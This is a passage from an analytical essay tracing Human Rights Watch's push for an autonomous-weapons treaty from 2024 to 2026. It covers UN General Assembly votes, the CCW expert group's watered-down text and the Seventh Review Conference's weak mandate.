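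This defence works better for the demand for a treaty than for the silence about the GGE. Diplomats knew what they had voted for, but journalists and the public, who also read press releases, mostly did not. Human Rights Watch could have given them a fairer picture by acknowledging in one sentence that the Assembly still preferred the Geneva talks, and then argued that this preference was a mistake.

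In a joint appeal to France on 15 January 2024, Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues, representing Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International France, Handicap International and the Observatoire des armements, a French arms research group, wrote that the resolution "could pave the way" for a treaty. They called negotiations outside the CCW "the only realistic way" to get strong rules soon and wanted states to prepare for them at the General Assembly's session later that year. This was a lot to ask of France, which had started the CCW talks a decade earlier and still supported handling the subject there in November 2023.

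In its release of 3 January, Human Rights Watch praised the Assembly, criticised the CCW and asked governments to promote negotiations, but did not say where those negotiations should take place. Docherty and Wareham had written more directly in March 2023 that it was time to "step outside the CCW". The vaguer wording was probably deliberate, because the release addressed all 152 states that voted yes, and some of them had just rejected a second forum. A government such as Pakistan, which wanted a treaty but only as a CCW protocol, could also do what Human Rights Watch asked without supporting talks outside the CCW.

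## What became of the call for a treaty, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch became specific about where states should negotiate. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch told him in a submission that the CCW "has run its course" and that negotiating a treaty there was "impossible". It wanted willing states to run their own process or the General Assembly to start one, and argued that either could produce a strong treaty in 15 months or less.

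### The case put to the Secretary-General

In most of the submission, Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty was necessary. In war, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would struggle with both duties, because they could not read the subtle cues that set a fighter apart in a mixed crowd and would lack the judgment to weigh harm against advantage as a situation changed. On accountability, it argued that convicting an operator who could not have predicted or controlled the weapon's actions would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that victims would face other obstacles in suing the manufacturer.

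Human Rights Watch also expected police forces to use these weapons. Under human rights law, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. An autonomous weapon cannot calm a threatening person by talking, as an officer sometimes can, and people may be less willing to surrender to a machine.

The argument about subtle cues gets weaker as AI improves, but the argument from dignity does not. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that letting it choose whom to kill reduces people to data points. Anyone who accepts this would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. But it will not persuade a government that cares mainly about the number of mistakes, which was the basis of Russia's argument in the First Committee.

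The proposed treaty would cover all autonomous weapons systems. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, along with the two bans and the regulations that Human Rights Watch already wanted in 2022. The bans would apply to development and production as well as use. Human Rights Watch also broke meaningful human control into requirements that negotiators could write into law: operators able to understand how the system works, predictable and reliable technology, and limits on where and how long the weapon operates.

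### The report, the second resolution and the New York talks

Guterres published his report on 6 August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries, and on 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. According to Human Rights Watch, researchers at Stop Killer Robots found that 47 of the 58 supported "some form of prohibitions or regulations". That figure does not measure support for a treaty, because the United States and its six partners had also described their 2023 draft articles as prohibitions and regulatory measures, although the articles rested on existing law.

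The call for a treaty by 2026 came from Guterres, who repeated it in the report. He also described the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions". Human Rights Watch quoted this to support moving to a new forum, but Guterres had written of discussions there, not negotiations.

On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged "open informal consultations" in New York for the following year. In its release on the vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) said the text contained no mandate to negotiate because a few states, "notably the United States", had "vigorously opposed" one. Unlike in January, it also named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that had repeatedly blocked treaty talks in Geneva.

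The 166 yes votes were a record and 14 more than in 2023, and Mary Wareham saw "wide and growing state support" in the result. The support was certainly wide, but there is little evidence that it was growing. The thirteen states that had voted yes in committee in 2023 but missed that year's Assembly vote all voted yes this time, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. They account for nearly all of the increase. In the First Committee, where 177 states voted or abstained in both years, the yes votes fell from 164 to 161.

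Several governments changed their position. Mali moved from no to yes, India from no to abstention, and Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates from abstention to yes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, though none of them had opposed the first resolution or abstained on it. Five of the six border Russia, and Romania borders Ukraine. Their governments were probably reluctant to support limits on weapons they might need against a larger army.

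Human Rights Watch urged governments to come to New York "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty". In April 2025, two weeks before the consultations, it published a report with the Harvard clinic. *A Hazard to Human Rights* argued that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, as well as the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. The timing made sense because the talks in Geneva had concentrated on the law of war.

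Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. That was half of the UN's members and barely more than the number at the CCW's annual meeting in 2023. States outside the CCW could now take part, but many stayed away, and those that came had no mandate to negotiate.

### The third resolution and the American no

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, which called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly had made no such request in 2023. The resolution also encouraged "further exchanges" among all states but did not schedule any, so there was no guarantee that more talks would follow the New York consultations.

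This was a mixed result for Human Rights Watch. The Assembly now wanted states to move towards negotiations, but in the forum that the group had declared hopeless.

The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The main changes since the first resolution were these:

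| State | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No |
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or not voting |
| Mali | No | Yes | Yes or not voting |

The most important change is that the United States voted no. Resolution 80/57 gave an even clearer leading role than the 2023 text had to the GGE, the forum the United States preferred, so the choice of forum cannot explain the vote. The phrase about future negotiations may have contributed, because the United States had considered them premature.

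A general change in US policy after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 probably mattered more. On the same day, according to the United Nations, the United States also voted against a resolution, adopted by 167 votes to 5, that merely arranged informal exchanges on military AI. The United States was one of three states to oppose a text on transparency in outer space.

Austria's careful wording in 2023 had kept the United States' support for two years. After the third vote, every government that Human Rights Watch had blamed for the 2021 failure, except India, was on record against the resolution.

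The loss of US support hardly affected the overall vote. The First Committee had approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In the Assembly's autumn 2026 session, 163 states were in support (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

### Why Human Rights Watch turned back to the CCW

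Meanwhile, from 2024, the GGE's Dutch chair prepared a "rolling text", a draft of elements that a future instrument might contain, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of this text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research project of Stop Killer Robots.

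The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Two days after the session, Human Rights Watch described the final report as "significantly watered down", but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged the CCW's parties to adopt a mandate in November.

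The final report describes what lethal autonomous weapons are, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the negotiators had removed much of what Human Rights Watch had asked for in May 2024:

- They deleted references to design and development, while Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the development of some weapons.
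- They narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law at the centre of *A Hazard to Human Rights*.
- They cut the reference to ethics.
- They dropped predictability and reliability, which Human Rights Watch considers parts of meaningful human control, along with explainability and traceability.

States could still use the report as a starting point, because they can add to a draft once negotiations begin. But under consensus rules, Russia and the United States could strike out the additions again.

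Human Rights Watch's main evidence of progress was that 76 states now supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a 55% majority of the convention's 128 parties. By the campaign's count, 110 or more countries had wanted a treaty in 2024, but many of them had only joined group statements in favour of one. The newer count was more significant because the states in it had accepted a text as the basis for talks.

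Human Rights Watch described the 70 states as "voting members of the CCW", which is misleading because the CCW decides by consensus. If negotiations there were impossible in 2024, the support of a majority did not change that in 2026. Taken literally, the new appeal contradicts the May 2024 submission.

It is easier to defend as a tactic. The Assembly had just directed the work to the CCW, and after November the next Review Conference would be about five years away. A mandate would start treaty talks sooner than any alternative. A refusal would strengthen the argument for leaving the CCW, as it had for mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch had also said since 2022 that work in the CCW could continue alongside talks elsewhere.

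Human Rights Watch probably still preferred another forum but was using the opportunity of the November conference. Its September statement would have been stronger if it had named an alternative, such as the Assembly or an independent process, because it left open what governments should do if the CCW refused. On 12 November, four days before the conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology.

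### How the Seventh Review Conference ended

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties open negotiations, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres asked for the same in a video message.

The first obstacle was a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, in which Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, 16 November. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

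A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold traced how the proposal then shrank:

| Stage | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing humanitarian law |
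| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, treaty supporters had given up the guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

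The American role is less clear. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible for weakening the text, but the last refusals he describes came from Russia alone. The language about codifying existing law resembles the American position of 2023. Because Russia held out to the end, the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked a mandate by itself. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants new rules, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told each other. But the Associated Press similarly reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia and that both powers wanted fewer limits on developing these weapons.

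The parties will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. This plan goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the plan a "significant achievement", though she admitted that it could also be seen as a glass half empty.

"Elaborate" can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's parties left open whether their "instrument" would be legally binding, and any one of them can still block a binding version.

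Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Human Rights Watch does not seem to have published a reaction of its own in the days after the conference.

Treaty supporters must now choose between waiting for the result in 2028 and starting treaty talks elsewhere sooner. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to leave the CCW. Rauf told Deen that the most committed governments were increasingly prepared to do so, but he expected their decision to depend on what the next two years of talks produced. The risk of waiting is that Russia and the United States can keep the talks going without ever agreeing to binding rules, while more armies come to rely on the weapons.

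Austria is the obvious candidate to lead a separate process, as Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. It put forward the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, and in April 2024 it hosted the largest conference on the subject so far, with representatives of 144 countries. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the failure in Geneva, the foreign affairs committee of its parliament voted unanimously for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).
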